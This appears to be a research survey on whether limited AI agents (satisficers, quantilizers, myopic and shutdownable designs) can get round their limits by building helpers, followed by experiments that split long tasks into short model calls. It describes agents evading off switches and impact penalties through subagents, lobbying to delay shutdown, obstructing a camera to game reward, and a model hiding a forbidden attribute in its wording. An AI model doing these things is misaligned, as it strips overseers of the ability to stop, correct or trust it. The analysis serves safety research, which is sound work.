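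The satisficer's threshold doesn't prevent this, because it sets only a minimum. If the helper makes the ninth paperclip on Tuesday and a million more by Friday, the plan still meets the threshold. To rule out such plans, the designer would have to penalize the helper's continued activity or require the satisficer to shut the helper down. Agents limited in time rather than in how much they try to achieve can also leave a helper running.

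Armstrong tried to design an agent that would keep satisficing after reaching its threshold, and reported that it didn't work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can reach the threshold once and then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new information can lower its estimate.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal to replace a satisficer's threshold with a limited random choice. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random from that part in proportion to the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10% of the distribution.

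Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property behind the method's guarantee. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. That factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If people doing a task would build an unrestrained maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses their behavior as its base distribution would build one at most one time in 100,000. A satisficer has no such bound, and MIRI notes that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize.

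This protection depends on the base distribution. Programmers often write scripts that search for the best answer, and they increasingly start other agents. If programmers hand a task to an optimizer in 5% of the demonstrations, and these demonstrations score highest, a 0.05-quantilizer will always hand the task to an optimizer. The bound of 20 times the base probability allows this, because 20 times 5% is 100%.

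The bound also weakens when the agent quantilizes repeatedly. If it makes 50 decisions and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10^50 times as probable as under the base distribution. A chain of 50 episodes has the same problem if the agent quantilizes each episode's plan separately. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then has to compare whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a standard model of step-by-step decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

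Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim: driving a car between two hills, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, agents trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better at hopping than simple imitation of human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These results support quantilizing as a defence against badly specified rewards, but they don't show whether it stops an agent from building a maximizer, because none of the tasks offered that option.

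### Adding an upper limit

Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer accepts an option only if the option's expected utility lies between a lower and an upper limit. In an example from the discussion of the 2011 post, the limits are 8 and 11 paperclips, so the satisficer rejects a maximizer expected to make a million.

But the limits apply to an average, so a gamble with an extreme outcome can still meet them. A 1% chance of starting a maximizer that makes 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise doing nothing, averages 10 paperclips, which is within the limits. The agent could also build a maximizer with a different goal, such as bringing the number of paperclips as close to 10 as possible. This maximizer would keep the average within the limits while using vast resources to count and guard the paperclips. An upper limit therefore rules out maximizers of the original utility function that are sure to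 succeed, but not maximizers in general.

Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target for the expected result, or a range around it, instead of a utility function to maximize. In each situation, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach. If the target lies between them, it can take one action that aims at or below the target and another that aims at or above it, and choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total match the target. Suppose the target is an expected four apples and the agent can buy either three or six. It buys three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4. After each step, the agent sets a new target for the rest of the task. This method provably meets any feasible target if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

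Meeting the target isn't enough to make the agent safe. An agent told to restore the average global temperature could meet that target in expectation by tossing a weighted coin between an ice age and runaway heating. The designers therefore use separate safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the world, to choose among plans that meet the target. They also want programmers to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes agents, such as language models, whose decisions come directly from one trained network. As of 2024, they had left Armstrong's problem of an agent that causes others to maximize outside the scope of their work.

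### A builder has to align its own successor

The argument assumes that a satisficer can build a maximizer of its own utility function. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI would find this about as hard as people do. A more capable AI with different goals could threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it could threaten people.

Salib's example is an AI that makes paperclips and considers building a better AI. Giving the new AI the same objective isn't necessarily safe. If the objective credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the new AI becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. The two could instead share one objective that counts all their paperclips, but training doesn't guarantee that an AI will adopt the objective it was trained on. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards,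 while its successor discovers casting and learns to value that. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal.

Salib cites an experiment in which training had this kind of effect. An AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, in an environment with more chests than keys. When it was later placed in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI that had learned such a goal couldn't easily pass it on, since the goal would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

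How much the danger Salib describes deters a satisficer depends on its threshold. Suppose a faithful successor would make 100 paperclips and an unfaithful one none. An agent with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips accepts the successor if it has at least a 9% chance of being faithful. An agent that caps its utility at 9 paperclips would rather make 9 for certain than take that risk. A cautious agent therefore has a strong reason not to build a successor, but Armstrong's satisficer can accept a large risk of failure.

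The objection is also weaker for simpler kinds of helper. Exact copies start with the same learned goals as the agent. Salib points out, however, that the copies would be rivals if those goals refer to the agent itself, and that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended. Running on faster hardware changes less, and Salib considers it a relatively low-risk form of self-improvement. A program that searches for the cheapest delivery route has an objective that its author can read and test, so an agent could start one even if it declined to train a more capable successor.

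Whether an AI hesitates also depends on when it notices the danger. Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to align a successor. In that case, they would wait until they had solved alignment. If the ability to self-improve came first, an AI would start improving itself and stop only when it saw the risk. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, takes the opposite view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim.

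### Small losses that grow along a chain

An agent that accepts slightly imperfect successors can end up with very bad ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that always come within ε of the best possible expected utility, with later rewards discounted. This resembles satisficing with a threshold just below the maximum. Such an agent can lose a great deal from being able to modify itself, whereas an earlier result showed that a perfect maximizer loses nothing.

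The reason is that the agent discounts reward by a factor of γ per step, so a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start. Because the agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, it may turn itself into an agent that will lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) from step t onwards. The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can earn when the reward per step is at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 0.1 at step 23. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could still earn.

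An agent that optimizes perfectly but is somewhat mistaken about its goal, its environment or the right discount also loses value, but Tětek and colleagues showed that the loss doesn't grow through self-modification, because the agent never accepts a successor that looks worse to it. The agent with slack does accept such successors, so the tolerance that lets a satisficer build a maximizer can also let it build something that serves its original goal badly.

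These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't predict that every such agent will deteriorate. It assumes that the agent can modify itself at any time, without limit and without using any resources, and that these changes have no direct effect on its rewards. It also assumes that nobody corrects the agent. A person who compared each successor with the original goal, instead of with the agent before it, could stop the losses from building up.

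## Time-limited and stoppable agents that can build helpers

A designer who isn't sure an agent's goal will stay modest can limit the agent directly. The designer might cap the agent's computing, running time or effect on the world, or make sure people can switch it off. But if the agent can start a helper, these limits may not apply to the helper. Whether the agent has a reason to start one depends on what the limit measures and what the agent gains from the helper's work.

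### The subagent problem

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) describes the general difficulty. Suppose people tell an AI to achieve a goal using only a certain number of computer cycles. The AI can spend those cycles building a subagent that has the same goal but no such limit. This obeys the rule to the letter, provided that building the subagent fits within the allowance. A limit on energy fails in the same way. An AI confined to an isolated computer can stay there while arranging for an unconfined copy of itself to be made.

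An off switch has the same weakness, because turning off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are doing the work. Armstrong thought that designers could motivate an AI to let people press the switch, but even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents too. *Human Control* (2023) therefore includes subagents in its formal version of the shutdown problem. The AI makes a decision, a person says whether it should shut down, and the AI makes a second decision. The AI counts as shut down only if its subagents have also stopped. If its first decision created subagents that resist correction, it may be unable to meet this condition even if it tries to obey.

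### What counts as a subagent

To forbid subagents or extend the limit to them, a designer would first have to define them, which Armstrong considered almost impossible. A subagent might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. His best attempt defined subagents as intelligences that plan and react to events. Such an intelligence would divert a meteor heading for Earth, for example, so an event that should have had a large effect would have a small one. A designer could test for this pattern, but the AI could build subagents that don't react in the way the test detects.

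In 2016, Armstrong tried grading helpers by how much information they process. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others forever. The right door will be announced a few seconds after the AI falls asleep, so the AI programs a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of success, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to succeed. This difference gives a rough measure of how much the robot decides for itself. But the measure also depends on the robot's tools. If a guard blocks the doors, an unarmed robot has to negotiate, while a robot with a powerful enough weapon needs to process very little information. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without a further idea.

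The office with 10,000 documents would face the same question about its scripts. Checking every document for a date involves no real decisions, while calling a model for each document involves thousands. If a ban on subagents covered only the script that calls a model, an agent could still leave the date-checking script running for months.

### Penalties for gaining power

Some designers avoid the problem of definition by subtracting an impact measure from the agent's reward. This penalizes the agent for changing the world too much or becoming too powerful. One such measure, attainable utility, estimates an agent's power by how well it could achieve goals other than its own.

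Armstrong's gridworld example from 2020 shows how a helper can defeat this measure. A robot in a very long corridor earns a reward of 1 when a robot is on a blue button at the far end. Along the corridor are alcoves with special squares, and a robot that reaches one of these can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want the robot to gain this power. They therefore calculate how much it could earn if it had a different goal, which was to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting. If the red button is worth Ω and the nearest special square is k moves away, the robot could earn

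Ω · γ^(k+1)

where γ is the discount per step, because the robot needs k moves to reach the square and one more to teleport. The penalty for any action is the amount by which it changes this figure, compared with doing nothing for that turn.

Suppose Ω is 1,000 and γ is 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a special square, so the figure is 729. Moving one step closer would raise it to 810, a penalty of 81, and moving one step further away would lower it to about 656, a penalty of about 73. The blue button is worth at most 10, the value of earning 1 on every turn forever. Either penalty would outweigh that, so the robot stays two moves from the nearest special square all the way along the corridor. It zigzags because some alcoves are deeper than others, but it reaches the blue button without being able to teleport at any point.

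The penalty stops working if the robot can build a second robot from materials within reach. Building it doesn't change the first robot's distance from the special square, so there is no penalty. The first robot then stands still, which also incurs no penalty, because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. Meanwhile, the second robot takes two moves to the special square and teleports to the blue button. This plan is better whenever walking to the button would take over three turns longer than building the second robot.

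The penalty fails because it measures only the first robot's power. A different measure, called twenty billion questions, tracks a huge number of facts about the world. The robot could still build a helper, but would gain little because the helper's changes would count as the robot's own. Designers can also compare the present with what would have happened if the first robot had never acted. In the corridor, this stops the second robot from pressing the red button but not from gaining the power to teleport. In general, a helper undermines a rule that an agent must never gain an ability, because the helper can have the ability instead, but it doesn't undermine a rule that the agent must keep one. A cap of 50 steps has the same weakness when it counts only one agent's steps.

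### Myopic agents and lasting processes

A myopic agent gains nothing from results after its own episode, so it has no reason to plan for them, but it may still start something that outlasts the episode. Suppose an agent has 50 steps to fix a program and earns a reward if all the tests pass by the end. At step 5, it might start a background process that reruns the tests after every edit, because this saves steps later in the episode. The process may keep running after the episode ends. Stopping it would take a step and gain the agent nothing, so the agent has a reason to leave it running if it has any other use for that step.

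*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that would remove even this incentive. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. Only an operator can start the next episode.

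BoMAI tries to maximize its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the rewards for that episode are final. A process outside the room can't help BoMAI in time, so it has no reason to start one. This myopia alone would not be enough, because if the same agent had an internet connection, outside helpers could be useful to it within the episode, and some of them might continue afterwards.

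This argument has a gap because BoMAI has to learn how its world works and could learn something slightly wrong. It might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, instead of the number the operator typed. Both beliefs fit all the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent with the mistaken belief could try to trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room. That process would be a helper that outlasts the episode and later changes the stored number.

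To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is closed needs memory only for the room. A hypothesis in which outside events change the current reward needs memory for those events too, so it should use more. They multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, once for every cell of memory it uses. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

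The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, that no information leaves the closed room, and that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. It also assumes that harmful hypotheses that predict accurately need more memory than the true one. As evidence that this last assumption can be tested, Cohen and colleagues cite a public leaderboard of game-playing agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. The guarantee applies only after enough episodes, though they give informal reasons for expecting the agent to be safe before then. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run. An agent that runs commands on a networked computer meets few of these conditions.

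### Short-term training and long loops

Builders can't give a system a short horizon just by training its model on short-term rewards. *MONA* replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval. This determines which behaviour training reinforces, but not how long people use the model afterwards. The paper notes that agents trained this way can still follow policies that work over long periods, as language models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. If an overseer approves of saving progress notes, the model learns to save them. When a script restarts the model 250 times, the model can use those notes to finish the office's whole job, even though no reward in training depended on a second episode.

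The method does prevent some long schemes. In one test, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. With a long enough optimization horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both into the hole. The fully myopic agent trained with the overseer's approval pushed in only one block, as intended.

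In another test, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Under MONA, it didn't. The researchers also tried basing MONA's approval on results, by having a separate, frozen model make the decision and scoring the outcome. The trained model then learned to signal nationality through tone again, which steered the frozen model's decision. A model trained to look only one step ahead can therefore learn to exploit another model if its reward depends on what the other model does.

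MONA also can't prevent a harmful plan that needs only one step. The paper advises designers to keep each step well below the size that could do unacceptable damage. A command that starts a hundred subagents is one step for the agent that issues it, so an overseer would have to judge the work all hundred would do before approving the command.

### Stoppable and unstoppable subagents in a car factory

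In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated agents that could choose whether to make their subagents stoppable. Corrigibility means that an agent doesn't resist when authorized people correct it or switch it off. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After step 6, people press a button to stop petrol production, and the agent then loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without any correction, the agent delays the press whenever it has enough influence.

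Holtman removes this incentive with a one-time payment when people press the button:

payment = value if the old goal had continued − value under the new goal

The agent then expects the same total no matter when someone presses the button, so it stops trying to influence that decision. As a side effect, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

Holtman then let the agent build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars and has its own subagent. One kind of subagent obeys a stop signal, the other ignores it, and both cost the same to build. After the press, an unstoppable line loses 20 points per step, while the main line earns only 10 by making electric cars. The designs responded differently:

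| Agent design | Choice of subagent | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full payment | Indifferent | No |
| Full payment, plus a penalty for situations that would be bad under the new goal | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the payment | Stoppable | Weak incentive |

The uncorrected agent makes the line stoppable because it foresees the losses after the press. The agent with the full payment ignores those losses, so it doesn't care which kind it builds, and it would choose an unstoppable subagent if that were slightly cheaper. The third design adds an extra penalty of 10,000 points in any situation where an agent with the new goal couldn't earn at least 5 points in total, and an unstoppable line creates such a situation. With 90% of the payment, the agent gives some weight to what happens after the press, but this also gives it a reason to lobby.

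None of the four designs solves the problem for a subagent that makes only petrol engines. The factory's score counts only complete cars, so an engine line that never stops doesn't lower it. Holtman considers adding a penalty for every unstoppable subagent, but this would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. For example, the agent might have founded and paid for a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After the button press, the agent could stop the payments, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

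Holtman expects capable agents to keep control of their helpers in most cases, because they can't be sure which subgoals they will have later and may want to redirect the helpers. For subagents, his proof of corrigibility relies on this expectation. A myopic agent has much less reason to keep control, since it doesn't care which goals anyone pursues after its episode. The simulated agents also had perfect knowledge of their small world. The results show which choices each scoring rule favours, but not whether a trained model would make them.

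### Copies, different agents and Thornley's reply

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making three if both runs last 50 steps, but it has no preference between making three in 50 steps and nine in 100. It therefore won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely.

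*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this behaviour. The agents collected coins in gridworlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. The researchers measured how evenly the agents chose between the possible game lengths, and how many coins they collected compared with the maximum for each length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. These scores concern the length of the agent's own game, so they don't show how long it would let a helper run.

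When someone asked whether such an agent might create others that do resist shutdown, Thornley agreed that it is hard to ensure agents always prefer shutdownable subagents, but gave reasons to think the danger is limited. An AI can copy itself by copying a long list of numbers, and exact copies would be just as neutral about shutdown. To make a capable helper without this neutrality, it would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of aligning its own successor. Thornley also thinks people would find it easier to watch for and train against the creation of such helpers than against every form of resistance to shutdown. An agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't give anything up to hide its subagents either, so people would probably notice them.

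The difficulty of alignment supports the first reason when the helper is more capable than its maker. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that an agent can create other optimizers by accident when it searches a large enough range of possible solutions. Such an agent wouldn't have to solve the alignment problem first, because it wouldn't know it was building a successor.

Thornley's reply is weakest when an agent can easily get a different helper. An agent on an ordinary computer can call another company's model, give its own model new instructions or write a program, all without training a new model. A program that restarts itself every hour has no preferences about shutdown. One commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* similarly argued that a world able to build one AI will have many tools for building others.

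Exact copies can be a problem too. If an agent starts 1,600 copies to check documents, people still have to find and stop all 1,600, even if none of them resists being switched off. The argument that the agent won't use resources to hide them helps only if hiding them takes resources and someone is looking for them. A background process that an agent starts for ordinary reasons may not appear in any log that people read, so it can stay hidden without any effort from the agent.

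## Experiments that split a long task into very short calls

A chain of short calls can continue as long as something restarts it, but one mistake can ruin all the work that follows. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. At p = 0.999, the chance of finishing without an error is about 37% for 1,000 steps and below 1 in 10^434 for a million. To complete a million steps without an error 95% of the time, a system could average only about one error per 20 million steps.

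This model fits a task in which every step depends on the one before and a single wrong step spoils the result. It fits other tasks less well. In the office's job, a missed error in one document leaves the other 9,999 results intact, and an agent that reruns its tests can find and repair its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also cites evidence that real errors aren't spread evenly. Coding agents show warning signs before they fail, and their failures cluster at a particular stage of the run.

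### A million moves in the Towers of Hanoi

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, the disk puzzle on which Montgomery and Durfee tested their planning agents. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests by other researchers, a single model had to write out the whole solution. Cognizant, whose lab led the new experiment, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks.

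The new system, MAKER, asks a model for only one move per call. Each call receives the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold puts into the next prompt. The prompt therefore stays about the same length, even after a million moves.

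Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. In normal-length replies, it made an error on the order of once in 1,000 moves. Error rates changed little as the number of disks grew. More advanced reasoning models were not much more accurate, and the researchers estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they compared.

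For each move, the scaffold makes at least three calls with the same prompt. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and counts the rest as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer has three more votes than any other. With this rule, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### How a lead of three votes makes errors rare

If the first three votes agree, the scaffold accepts the answer. If only the second vote differs, the scaffold accepts the common answer after five votes, when it leads four to one. A wrong answer can win only by getting three votes ahead of the right one.

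The chance of this follows from a comparison of vote sequences. Suppose, as a worst case, that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. One sequence in which the right answer wins is right, wrong, right, right, right. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Whichever answer wins, it has exactly three more votes than the other, so the swap replaces three factors of p with three factors of 1 − p. Every sequence that ends in an error is therefore less likely than its counterpart by the same factor, ((1 − p)/p)^3. For a required lead of k votes,

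P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a small lead makes a large difference:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | About 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | About 99.9% |

Voting can also make up for a much weaker model. If each call were wrong one time in ten, requiring a lead of eight votes would give a better than 95% chance of a perfect run.

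### How the cost grows with length

Meyerson and colleagues give the expected cost of a run as approximately

cost ≈ c · s · k / (v · (2p − 1))

Here c is the price of one call, s is the number of steps, k is the required lead, and v is the share of replies that pass the length and format checks. Since p and v were both close to 1, MAKER needed about three calls per move, or a little over three million in all.

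The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s · ln s. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer. For a 95% chance of success, a lead of two is enough for 1,000 steps, three for a million and four for a billion. The calls for one step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

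In the same analysis, if each call makes several moves, two replies support each other only if they agree on the whole sequence, which is rare for long sequences. If the error rate per move stayed at one in 1,000, completing the task with calls of 1,000 moves would cost nearly twice as much as with calls of one move, and calls of 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much. Calls of 50 moves would be about 30% cheaper than calls of one move, because with fewer votes to win, a lead of two is enough. The arithmetic therefore doesn't require splitting a task into single moves, but in practice models become less reliable as their replies get longer, which favours shorter calls.

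### When calls make the same mistake

Voting works only if different calls seldom make the same mistake on the same move. If the model gives the same wrong answer to one position 60% of the time, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten cuts this to under 2%, because more votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win. A single such position among a million would probably make the run fail.

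Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This was good evidence against widespread shared errors, but such a sample can easily miss a few bad positions among a million. The full run did contain some, including the one at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and illegally moved disk 13 onto it. The replies with this move gave two different versions of the new position, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

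Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model miscounted the legal moves and reasoned in circles until it reached the token limit. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. This happened far more often when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Rejecting both kinds of reply removed some of these double errors.

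Shared errors can be much more common on harder tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, reports that a model with the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever random seed it uses. If the average correlation between the errors of two attempts is ρ, then N attempts are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 votes in this example. Prompting each attempt to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem in the mathematics study.

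Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. This is a problem for designs such as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also combines small steps with voting and assumes that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. Errors were close to independent for moves in a simple puzzle with the strategy in the prompt, but builders would have to test this again for each new kind of step.

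### A plan that people supplied

Cognizant describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues defined a step, wrote the strategy into every prompt and knew in advance how many moves the solution needed. Each call had to apply a two-part rule to a list of disks, much as each call in Schuurmans's proof applied one rule of a Turing machine. A short program can solve the puzzle without a model, but the researchers chose it because they could make it as long as they liked and check every move.

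The experiment shows that calls limited to one move each can reliably carry out a very long plan. The calls didn't have to plan ahead, because the strategy already determined the right move in every position. Restricting the information available to each call therefore didn't limit the length of the whole task.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps could make AI safer, because people can restrict and audit each call more easily, and separate agents have less opportunity to collude. But this applies only to what one call can do by itself. To tell what a million moves will add up to, a reviewer would also have to examine the strategy and the loop.

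In a smaller trial on multiplication, the researchers let the models find the steps. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. Other agents voted on the proposals, solved the smallest parts and voted on the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. The agents can get both the split and the combination wrong in this trial, whereas the researchers had made sure both were right in the puzzle.

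### When the model has to choose the parts

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala et al., 2025) tests a method in which the model does all the splitting. The model either classifies a problem as small enough to solve directly or lists smaller ones. It treats each of these in the same way, then merges the answers. For example, to work out whether Tyrnava and Tindaya are in the same country, it first finds where each one is, Finland and Spain, and then answers no. A subproblem can also refer to the answer to another one, in which case the scaffold solves that one first. Each call that splits a problem includes only that problem and some worked examples, so the problem's description must contain everything the model needs.

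The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with two simple tasks. In one, the model took a particular letter from each word in a list and joined the letters. In the other, it replaced each word with its length and then reversed the list. They compared the method with step-by-step reasoning in a single call, repeated several times so that both used similar amounts of computation. Splitting did not help with short lists. It began to outperform the single-call method somewhere between 10 and 20 words on the letter task, and between five and seven on the reversal task, and it also took less time. The worked examples in these tests came from other kinds of problem, so the model was not copying a split people had prepared for the task.

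The crossover occurs because, without repairing mistakes, the method succeeds only if the split, the merge and every part are correct. Suppose the model splits and merges correctly 90% of the time each, and solves each of four parts 95% of the time. It then succeeds overall 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95^4, or about 66%, of the time. That is better than a direct attempt that works half the time, but worse than one that works 80% of the time. The method beats a direct attempt only if splitting and merging are together more reliable than solving the problem directly, and each part is easier than the whole.

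The model could sometimes recover from a bad split because the merging prompt allowed it to correct mistakes in the parts. For example, if the model referred to an earlier answer in the wrong format, a subproblem might be to reverse a list that was missing. When merging, the model could see the original problem, and it then ignored the useless answer and tried to solve the whole problem itself. This works only if the whole problem is small enough for one call. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also warn that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, don't split easily.

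*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that split long inputs and call other models on the pieces. They often recovered from a poor first split, but it still affected the result. Including an example decomposition in the prompt greatly improved performance, even when the example was unrelated to the task.

Several later projects train models to divide work. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) has the model list more than three subproblems of a mathematics problem before attempting a solution. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) also trains an agent to decide when to delegate, how to word the subtasks and how to combine the results.

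An agent that delegates has to judge work it didn't see. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each subproblem gets a separate context and only the answer returns to the parent, which keeps the parent's context short but hides the working from it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split problems, solve the parts and write criteria for checking whether the delegated work is done. The training uses a separate signal for the criteria instead of rewarding them by the success of the whole task. Otherwise, because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, it could learn to write criteria that its work easily meets, which would raise the scores without improving the work.

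### People who each worked for ten minutes

Ought, a research organization, ran relay trials in which participants took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming. Each participant had about ten minutes, read the notes that earlier participants had left in a shared document, and added to them. One proposed problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes.

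The experiment mostly went badly, according to a second-hand account from one participant. People used up their time trying to understand the notes and repeated one another's work, and progress rarely accumulated. Eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn, much as the merging call did when it received a useless answer.

Some parts did suit a ten-minute turn. In the forum discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The organizer wanted to gauge how hard this kind of collaboration is, and a commenter pointed out that a single experiment is only a small data point.

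Participants in the relay had to decide what to pass on, a difficulty that MAKER avoided. In the Towers of Hanoi, each call needs only the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. In a half-solved mathematics problem, nobody knows in advance which observations will matter, so a participant must either write down a great deal, which takes time to read, or leave out something that a later participant needs.

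Before the first game, one AI safety researcher predicted that the cube problem would take more than fifty times as long because explaining partial ideas to someone else is hard. At fifty times, a problem that takes one person five hours would take 250 hours, or 1,500 people working ten minutes each. The researcher thought that 30-minute turns would work much better.

### The dispute over problem factorization

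Ought designed its trials to test an idea from AI safety called problem factorization. A person, or a model that imitates one, gets a hard question and a short time to answer it, and can pass subquestions to others, who can do the same. Proponents hope that a large tree of such helpers could answer questions far harder than any one of them could answer alone, while each does only a small piece of work that people can understand.

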